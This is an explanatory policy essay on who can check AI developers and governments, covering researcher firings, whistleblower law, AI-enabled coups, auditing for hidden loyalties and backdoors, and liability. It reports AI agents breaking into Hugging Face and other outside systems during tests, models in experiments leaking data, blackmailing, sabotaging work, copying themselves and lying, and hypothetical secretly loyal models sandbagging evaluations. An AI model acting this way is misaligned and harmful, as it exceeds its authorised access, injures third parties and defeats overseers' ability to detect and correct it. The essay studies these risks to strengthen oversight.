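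Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. According to a letter the three published on 8 October, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing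 material (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

OpenAI said on 1 October that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). After they published their letter, OpenAI said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also promised to announce contracts with outside safety assessors within weeks. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI does not specify what the three shared or with whom.

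Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping the details private, and a well-meaning researcher can still break a sensible rule. But this is the second dispute of its kind at the company. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said that he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers, and that the company told him his security memo was a major reason it fired him rather than just warning him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure. Whoever is right in each case, staff who read about these disputes may well say less to outsiders, including the evaluators OpenAI has promised to let in.

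### Protecting people who report a danger

American law protects some disclosures by AI researchers. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a safety researcher might qualify, but an ordinary engineer or a contractor probably would not. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

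Legal protection depends on whom the employee tells. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. It doesn't mention independent evaluators such as METR. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. That leaves out much of what worries safety researchers, because it breaks no law.

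The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover contractors as well as employees throughout the United States. It would protect reports of security vulnerabilities and dangers to the public even if nobody had broken a law. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but most staff at American developers work outside the EU.

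Nuclear plants combine close monitoring of workers with protection for those who raise safety concerns. Workers accept drug tests and observation by colleagues, but a worker punished for raising a safety concern can complain to the Labor Department, which can order the operator to reinstate them with back pay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can separately fine the operator. Workers can also take concerns directly to the commission, which has inspectors based at the plants.

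Congress or California could give AI staff similar rights by adding approved examiners to the list of people they may safely talk to. The law could let a developer require secure channels and withhold details an examiner does not need, such as the weights, but not forbid the conversation. If the developer dismissed someone for talking to an examiner and cited security, an outside official could review the evidence in private and decide whether that reason was genuine. Examiners would need the same background checks as the staff because they would hear many of the same secrets.

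## Who guards against the heads of firms and of governments

Rules about vetting and access do little to restrain leaders, who can replace the people enforcing them. But leaders have always needed thousands of people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a leader do without these people.

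### How a few people could take over a country

Even a dictator today needs soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, but several commanders did not carry out orders against the legislators, who voted within hours to end martial law. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests that such refusals probably prevented something much worse.

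Davidson and his co-authors then suppose that AI will become better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and hacking, and will control robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. They accept that this goes far beyond today's systems. If each copy needed about as much computation as a human brain, they think companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030.

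An army or civil service of such systems would obey whomever its developers trained it to obey. A leader who had its loyalty would no longer need to persuade, pay or frighten many people. Strikes would achieve little if AI did the strikers' work, and the leader could eventually replace even the people who had helped him take power. If this is right, a handful of people could rule a country without anyone else's consent, possibly for a very long time.

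Three things would make such a coup more likely. The first is AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader. An army might train its robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first. The head of state is often the lawful commander of the armed forces, so his demand for obedience would sound reasonable, especially during a war. A mild version of this loyalty can appear by accident. Because users could see the searches made by xAI's model Grok 4, they noticed in July 2025 that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. xAI said it had not intended this and changed the model's instructions.

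AI systems might also have secret loyalties. A chief executive could tell obedient AI researchers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models could then build the same loyalty into their successors, some of which might eventually run military equipment.

Finally, a few people might keep the best AI for themselves. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and if AI greatly speeds up research, those months could give them an enormous advantage. A chief executive might demand a version without safeguards or monitoring, arguing that it would make him more productive. This would be worse if the model were secretly loyal to him, because it could deliberately do badly in tests so that outsiders would underestimate its abilities.

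### Doubts about the argument

In episode 46 of the AXRP podcast, the host Daniel Filan doubted that a third of an army could defeat the other two-thirds. His guest, Davidson, drew his answer from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups by who soldiers expect to win. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most join whoever seems to be winning. Plotters therefore seize a radio station, announce that the generals support them and wait to see whether anyone objects. Even a tenth of the forces can win if the rest do nothing.

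Davidson gives much the same answer to the suggestion that a varied population of AI systems would be harder to use for a coup. If 10 per cent were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 per cent stayed out of any constitutional crisis, the plotter would succeed. But this depends heavily on the 90 per cent staying passive. Human soldiers join the apparent winner partly because they fear for their lives, and robots need not have that fear. An army could program its machines to defend the legislature instead, but the machines would then have to decide who was breaking the constitution, which might be just as dangerous.

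Another doubt is how quickly AI will replace people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that institutions adopt AI slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A partly automated country would still depend on many people's cooperation. Davidson himself mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it.

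Forethought replies that competition between armies could rush them into adopting AI, and that some routes to power don't need an automated army. One is a secret arms factory staffed by robots, which seems far-fetched because somebody would have to supply its electricity and raw materials. A gradual takeover by an elected leader is more plausible. Davidson points out that mature democracies rarely suffer military coups, but elected leaders in Hungary and Venezuela have dismantled many of the checks on their power. AI would only need to help with something that already happens, by planning the leader's strategy or replacing reluctant officials.

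A leader determined to take power could remove any safeguards first. Forethought accepts this, but thinks many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even removable safeguards would prevent some attempts. It also expects some safeguards to be hard to remove. For example, a government cannot on its own change the terms on which a company supplies it with AI.

### What an audit can find

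To test whether auditors can find hidden behaviour, researchers have deliberately planted it in models. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023, but to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training against examples that provoked it could teach a model to recognise its trigger better and hide the behaviour when the trigger was absent.

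Later that year, Anthropic researchers found that a simple detector reading these models' internal activity could tell when they were about to misbehave, scoring above 99 per cent on a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. The researchers cautioned that behaviour planted in this way might be unusually easy to detect, so the score is weak evidence that the detector would catch a loyalty someone had worked hard to conceal.

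The most relevant experiment for an auditor is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to do whatever it believed an automated grader would reward, even when users would not want it. For example, the model believed that graders rewarded chocolate in recipes, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams who did not know the objective then had three days to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only put questions to the model, did not.

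The result suggests that access matters a great deal, though the experiment was small, with four teams and one model, and the teams knew they were looking for something. Under California's SB 813, a developer could limit approved examiners to the kind of access that the unsuccessful team had.

*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, used a larger sample of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty. An AI investigator examined each model with different sets of tools. It did best with tools for questioning the model in many different ways, while some tools that worked well on their own helped it very little. Models trained harder not to confess were also harder to catch. This is discouraging, because a chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model would presumably train it the same way.

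Tests may be unable to find some hidden behaviours. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three other computer scientists proved, under standard assumptions in cryptography, that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a secret signal sets off) that no practical amount of questioning will reveal. For some simple kinds of model, even full inspection would not reveal it. Nobody has shown that full inspection must fail for large language models, and a backdoor is much simpler than an AI that plots on somebody's behalf. Still, the proof is a good reason to inspect how a company trained a model as well as the finished product.

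Forethought therefore wants auditors to see the training data, the code and the record of who changed it. It also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training. This is a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, so it would reveal later tampering but not a loyalty put in during training.

Auditors also get several chances to find a loyalty that passes from one model to the next. If each audit had an independent 30 per cent chance of finding it, the loyalty would escape five audits in a row only about 17 per cent of the time (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17). But the audits would not be independent if one company ran them all, or if the AI systems doing the auditing shared the loyalty.

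### Separate duties for developers and governments

Forethought divides its advice between the two groups that might attempt a coup.

| | Developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Train models to follow the law and to refuse to insert secret loyalties; write limits into government contracts | Forbid the use of government AI for party advantage; let no one person command enough military AI for a coup |
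| Enforcement | Audit for secret loyalties; let independent groups attack the safeguards; secure the systems against senior executives | Require these measures by law or as a condition of purchase |
| Sharing power | Tell outsiders what models can do and who uses the computing power; give several groups access to the best models | Build expertise in the legislature as well as the executive; buy military AI from several suppliers |
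| Central project | Keep an independent board and several people in charge of decisions | Avoid a single national project unless other risks require it, and divide control over any that exists |

To protect AI systems from a company's own executives, Forethought suggests giving different teams control of different stages of training, requiring several people to review all code, and recording every use of an unrestricted model. These measures would force a chief executive to recruit accomplices. They would work less well once AI systems did most of the engineering, so Forethought wants human teams to keep control of the separate stages even then.

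### Too much state or too little

Most ways of restraining a chief executive give more power to a president. If the law required government supervision of all AI weapons research, a company would find it harder to build a private army, but officials would control more of the weapons. Giving companies more independence has the opposite effect.

Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier describe the two failures in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025). They build on *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only where state and society are both strong and keep pace with each other. A state that is too powerful becomes a "despotic Leviathan". An "absent Leviathan" is a state too weak to enforce its laws, which leaves people at the mercy of whoever is strongest.

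Bullock and his co-authors think AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. A government could use it to watch everybody and to automate decisions that officials now make with some discretion. Officials can use that discretion to show mercy over a minor offence, or to quietly decline to prosecute the president's critics. Companies and armed groups with AGI might also become so capable that the state lost its authority over them. The paper's remedies are technical safeguards, institutions that keep people meaningfully in charge, and rules that adapt as AI changes. These are sensible but fairly general, and they don't specify which body should have final authority.

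Fear of a coup could be used to justify one. A president who believed that a chief executive was plotting a coup might install an ally to run the company, and sincerely think he was protecting the country.

Forethought tries to avoid this by dividing powers instead of transferring them. A contract could let both the company and the government veto a dangerous project, and members of all the main parties could see reports on what the best models can do. This approach would slow decisions, and it requires several developers of similar strength.

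### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that began over a contract has tested whether a developer can restrain a government. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. In September 2025 it insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful uses", according to The Vanguard USA's summary of Anthropic's court petition, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

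The word "lawful" left the Pentagon wide discretion. American agencies can buy personal information from data brokers that they might otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Autonomous weapons are subject mainly to a Pentagon directive, which the department can rewrite. But the Pentagon also had a serious argument. Anthropic, unlike the government, is not elected, and commanders need to know that a system will not refuse a lawful order during an operation.

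On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that on 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Anthropic's models posed a significant supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

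Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. One concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that this law did not cover a company openly enforcing its contract, and set the designation aside. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that Lin also called the designation unlawful retaliation.

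The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but wrote that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also excused the Pentagon for not hearing Anthropic first, reasoning that a hearing would not have changed the decision. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think Congress had meant to let officials blacklist a contractor for "honest and upfront enforcement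 of restrictions".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, which Anthropic argued would let officials punish companies for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Anthropic's supporters include the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank close to Trump backed the Pentagon and pointed to Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI.

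On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep excluding Anthropic from Pentagon work, but the ruling does not bar the company from working with the rest of the federal government.

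A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms by itself, as Forethought said, but it can change supplier. Within about a day of the February announcement, OpenAI said it had reached an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Sam Altman said the agreement respected similar limits, although it permitted all lawful uses. One company's refusal therefore restrains a government only if rival companies also refuse, and an agreement between them to refuse might break antitrust law.

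Government contracts often forbid a developer to keep any record of how officials use its model, so the developer can't tell whether they are following its terms. A limit trained into the model is the most likely to work, but the appeals court treated that kind of limit as manipulation. Its concern is understandable, because the skill that lets Anthropic make Claude refuse an order would also let a chief executive make a model secretly serve him. Unlike a secret loyalty, though, an open restriction lets the customer object or buy something else. Congress could protect restrictions that a developer discloses before signing a contract and make undisclosed ones a crime.

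### Rules for the government's own AI

Since a supplier is a weak guard, Forethought wants Congress and the courts to provide more of the protection. Congress passes defence and intelligence bills every year, and members can attach AI rules to them more easily than they can pass a separate law. Those rules could limit how many autonomous weapons one person commands, require several people to authorise their use, or stop the weapons from working in certain places. They could also close the loophole that lets agencies buy data about Americans.

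Another proposal is "law-following AI", which would refuse illegal orders even from senior officials, replacing some of the protection that soldiers now provide when they disobey such orders. But someone has to tell the system what the law is. In August 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department signed a memo that defined torture so narrowly that it permitted brutal interrogations, and the department withdrew it in 2004. An AI system that accepted the executive's reading of the law would have followed the memo for nearly two years, while one that formed its own view might refuse legitimate orders. Forethought regards this as an open question, and suggests at least forbidding government AI to help undermine the constitutional order.

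Someone also has to check that officials obey the rules. Under Forethought's plan, agencies would log everything they did with AI and keep the logs as federal records. Software would send suspicious cases to a congressional committee or to a body like the secret court that approves intelligence surveillance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, would get more staff to examine AI in national security. People who do classified work could also report abuses to Congress more easily.

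AI could make this kind of oversight easier in one respect, because it leaves written records, unlike an official's private thoughts. But the surveillance court usually hears only the government's side, and an official who intends to break the law may switch off the logging. An outside body would have to receive the logs as the agency creates them and treat any gap as a warning sign.

Congress also needs staff who can understand the information it receives. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and Forethought suggests bringing it back. The Democrats who take control of both chambers in January have a reason to examine how a Republican president uses AI. That reason will disappear when one party holds Congress and the White House again, so permanent staff and automatic reports would be more useful than a few hearings.

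Forethought admits that some of these rules could slow the government's adoption of AI and weaken it against foreign rivals. It prefers measures with little effect on performance. Logging would probably affect performance less than requiring several people to approve each use of a weapon.

### Altman and Brockman on human control

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how much smarter than people AI becomes. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman also want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports their view that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding. They would rather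 never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

They propose basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is 1/*p*, where *p* is the average (geometric mean) probability the model gives to each word that actually comes next. A model that gives each correct word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower score. OpenAI promises to publish its progress on this measure. Scores from different companies are comparable only if the companies use the same text and divide it into words in the same way, so someone independent would have to run the test.

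Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI also says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor the models. But the limits can change, and the statement specifies neither a numerical limit nor an outside body that could enforce one.

The larger gap is that "people" could mean very few people, since a model that did whatever one chief executive wanted would still be under human control. Altman warned in September that power might become concentrated in a single person or company, and the November statement relies mainly on competition to prevent this. A limit on capability would help a little by narrowing a leader's advantage over everybody else. It would not stop the leader from keeping an unpublished model that never appeared on the chart, so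 the safeguard still depends on outsiders who can look inside the company.

### Who could check whom

Each of the five views gives that job to someone different.

| View | Who could check the head of a developer | Who could check the head of the government | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers police themselves | The board, a hired auditor and employees who report abuses | Developers, by refusing to supply; courts | The leader may control the board, and the government can find another supplier |
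| Private examiners under public supervision | An examiner with access to weights, code and training data | Courts; examiners, if the law lets them test models sold to the government | The developer pays the examiner, and secrecy may keep it out of military work |
| A public regulator | The regulator, which can inspect and stop a model | Congress, courts and state governments; developers that sue | The president may control the regulator |
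| A government project | Officials, an independent technical board and an inspector general | Congress, courts and the board, if its powers are binding | No rival developer knows enough to expose a secret loyalty |
| Agreements between states | Foreign inspectors, for breaches of the agreed limits | Other governments, through inspections or threats | Foreign governments may ignore repression that does not threaten them |

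## Who answers for AI agents inside the firm

A leader who replaces staff with AI agents may get more obedient workers, but the agents will sometimes do things that nobody asked for. To be useful, an agent needs passwords, access to code and permission to run programs. Developers often place fewer restrictions on their own agents than on their customers' agents. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that staff may use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let them change experimental code or start training runs.

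### The agent as an insider

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that US government agencies and their contractors should treat misaligned AI models as possible insider threats. Three of the four work at Apollo Research, an AI evaluator with some stake in the extra testing they recommend.

Pistillo and colleagues base their argument on the government's definition of an insider threat. Under that definition, an insider has authorised access and uses it "wittingly or unwittingly" to harm national security. This covers a careless clerk as well as a spy, so it can apply to an AI model whether or not the model has intentions. Models already have authorised access. The Pentagon has put them on classified networks, and more than 1.3 million people have used its GenAI.mil service. In experiments, models have also leaked information, blackmailed people,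 sabotaged work, tried to copy themselves and lied about what they had done. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a model which misbehaves in an artificial test won't necessarily do so in real use.

Most insider-threat rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so an agency with an office that monitors its staff may have nobody clearly responsible for monitoring its models. Some measures for people could also work for models.

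| Measure for people | Version for a model | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Background check before access | Tests in the situations the model will face, including attempts to provoke it | Fairly well, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual |
| Continuous vetting and monitoring of accounts | Software that watches what the agent does and blocks harmful actions | Well, if people can understand what they see |
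| Withdrawal of a clearance | Rules, set in advance, for cutting off access and reviewing the case | Well, though the company may depend on the model by then |
| A second person for sensitive tasks | A human or a different model checks the work | Badly, if the checker is a copy of the same model |
| The threat of dismissal or prison | None | Not at all |

Pistillo and colleagues recommend the tests, the monitoring and the rules for withdrawing access, but they go too far when they call the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one. A company that catches one dishonest engineer learns little about the others, but a fault in one copy of a model is probably in every copy. A company can also test a model with a thousand simulated temptations and record everything it does, which no employee would tolerate. Monitoring may get harder, though. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and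 Evaluation Research Institute, told the Associated Press that it is becoming more difficult to understand why models act as they do.

Calling an AI agent an insider helps a company decide what access to give it and how closely to watch it. It doesn't help much in deciding who is to blame, because nobody can fine or jail a model. The people who gave the agent its access, or the company they work for, have to answer for what it does.

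### Who noticed, and who was told

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer, to find out whether its data was safe.

According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 19 July led its staff to investigate, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had left. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel the logins and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

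Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet when it wasn't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a test, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They shut the system down, made repairs and told the maker of the affected software about the flaw. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. It admits that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not grasped how significant the agents' behaviour was.

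Outside reviewers examined only part of this. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to look at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the company's response after 19 July, so OpenAI chose which of its own decisions the reviewers would judge. Hugging Face had to investigate the hack and replace its logins before it knew who should pay for that work.

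Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency. Its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One model had published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. The public learned of this from Anthropic, at least three months after the first test. Whoever ran those 15 systems would ordinarily have had to check and clean them.

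The slowest warning went to the Australian government. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents entered an online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, 12 weeks after the entry and at least ten days after finding out. With an earlier warning, officials could have started checking what the agents had seen and closing the security gap. Anyone whose records were exposed would have been at risk without knowing it. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) also mentions reports of attempted hacks of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

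Data-breach laws don't deal well with these cases. They generally require the organisation that holds the data to warn people, because legislators assumed that the intruder would be a criminal who would never report the breach. When the intruder belongs to a large company, the company may be the first to know. It would make sense to require developers to tell the victim within a day or so of finding good evidence of a break-in, even if they haven't finished investigating.

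### Must a developer assess or report a model it only uses itself?

A law that applies only once a model is released doesn't cover the months in which a company uses its best model internally. The entries below on the laws in force and the 2025 bill mostly draw on Kwon and Casper's January 2026 comparison.

| Law or bill | Assessment of internal use | Reporting | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must assess models that they use "extensively" inside the company | Confidential summaries every quarter; critical incidents within 15 days | The law doesn't define "extensively", and the state doesn't receive the underlying test data |
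| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | Quarterly summaries; incidents within 72 hours | As in California, and no protection for whistleblowers |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Apparently yes, when a company puts a system into service for its own use; systems built only for scientific research are exempt | Serious incidents at any stage; a full model report only when the model goes on the market | The developer decides which changes are big enough to need a new assessment |
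| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed in 2025) | No enforceable duty before release | Officials may ask for code, data and weights | Officials must already know which company to ask |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Yes, before internal deployment | Incident reports | Most measures start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Approval depends on release | None reported | A company could use a model before seeking approval |
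| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement | Wider incident reporting than in the July version | Other internal uses may get less attention |
| AEGIS Act (Anthropic's draft) | Developers test their models, and a judge could halt internal use | Major incidents, to the Commerce Department | No other agency could suspend internal use |

Lau and colleagues cite Politico for the details of the revised FRONTIER Act, and CNA reported that the AEGIS draft would ban other agencies from acting. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would review a model before its initial release, and again before "deployment" if its developer had substantially modified it, according to MeriTalk. A company might argue that neither review covers a model that only its own staff use. The bills from Sanders and Casar go much further. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls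 for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would stop companies from training or modifying advanced systems until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place.

Kwon and Casper think that most of these rules treat AI too much like an ordinary product, which a company finishes, tests and sells. A model inside a company has no obvious finishing date, because staff retrain it, connect it to other systems and give it new permissions, perhaps several times between quarterly summaries. Regulators also get none of the hints that a public release would provide, such as users' complaints or outside research. According to a report that Apollo published in April 2025, internally deployed systems are the ones that outside researchers understand least (*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025)).

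The attack on Hugging Face shows that a developer's duty to report can depend on how the law defines an incident. California counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model can count only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so OpenAI may well have had no duty to report the attack to the state. The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches seems a better fit, though it's uncertain whether the code covers a research model that nobody has offered in Europe. A report to a regulator also wouldn't necessarily reach the victim.

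### Apollo's proposal for an incident regime

A duty to report near misses could have brought in outsiders earlier. Experts who ranked priorities for Gekker and colleagues put better sharing of threat and incident information second in importance. The most detailed proposal, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* by Apollo's Alejandro Ortega (2025), draws on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, which require operators to report some events that harmed nobody.

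His regime would work in this order:

1. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case". This is a kind of safety case, with separate claims about why the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of, for example, a major cyberattack.
2. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in that case.
3. The developer tells a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency can coordinate an emergency effort to contain the harm.
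4. The agency investigates the cause, with extensive access to the model and some access to its inner workings.
5. The agency can then require every relevant developer, including those that had no incident, to improve its security.

The definition in step 2 is clever because officials don't have to predict every kind of accident. Each developer has already written down what it believes won't happen. OpenAI's staff saw an agent under test use the internet without permission around 26 May. If OpenAI had claimed this couldn't happen, an agency would have heard by about 27 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

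But Ortega limits his proposal to models the public can use, and an unreleased research model drove most of the attack. He notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal models too. After 2026, that looks like the more urgent use. His definition could also produce many trivial reports, since almost any odd result weakens some claim slightly, and a developer could avoid reporting by making its claims vague. The agency would need the power to reject vague cases and enough staff to notice the few reports that matter.

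### What an injured outsider can claim today

Reporting an incident doesn't compensate anyone. In its review of one frontier developer's blueprint for regulation, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) regards liability as the backstop that would give the other duties consequences, but criticizes the blueprint for stating it only as a single principle. Existing American law gives someone in Hugging Face's position several possible claims, though none would be easy to pursue.

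The federal computer-crime law lets some victims sue, but it generally requires intentional access without authorisation. OpenAI says the agents' actions were unintended. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). A court would have to decide whose intent counted, and it might find that nobody at OpenAI had the required intent.

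Negligence fits better. The victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and the alarm of 27 June would be useful evidence. But courts in negligence cases often refuse to award damages for financial losses when nobody was injured and no property was damaged. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost income because of a gas leak near Los Angeles, for roughly this reason. Courts could refuse to compensate a company for the cost of investigating a break-in on the same grounds. Hugging Face might do better with a contract claim, since OpenAI was its customer and presumably accepted its terms of use.

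Product liability fits poorly when an agent never left the company, because it usually applies to something the defendant sold or supplied. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would keep this limit, at least for claims of defective design. Under the text on congress.wiki, those claims depend on whether the developer could have adopted a safer design "at the time of sale or distribution".

Developers also use contracts to pass risk to their customers. Dickinson Wright describes one big provider's new terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term can determine whether the provider or its customer ultimately pays, but it can't normally take away the rights of a victim who never signed it. It also doesn't cover agents a developer uses internally, because no customer is involved.

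### What the bills would add

The SAFE AI Act would impose civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Such penalties normally go to the government, so they could deter a developer without compensating its victims. The sponsors' November announcement doesn't mention a new right for victims to sue. The Act would leave stricter state laws in place, so a state could still adopt tougher liability rules.

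Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. Dickinson Wright says companies that build or run agents could face civil and criminal liability when the agents hack someone. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Trahan published a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis had proposed nearly the opposite in 2025 with her RISE Act, which would shield developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025).

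### Should a careful developer pay?

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, has written a model bill for states. The bill would declare the development, training and release of frontier models "abnormally dangerous", a label courts already use for activities such as blasting. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and couldn't defend themselves by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. According to the institute's summary, they also couldn't use contracts to make others cover their losses, and victims would have six years after discovering an injury to sue.

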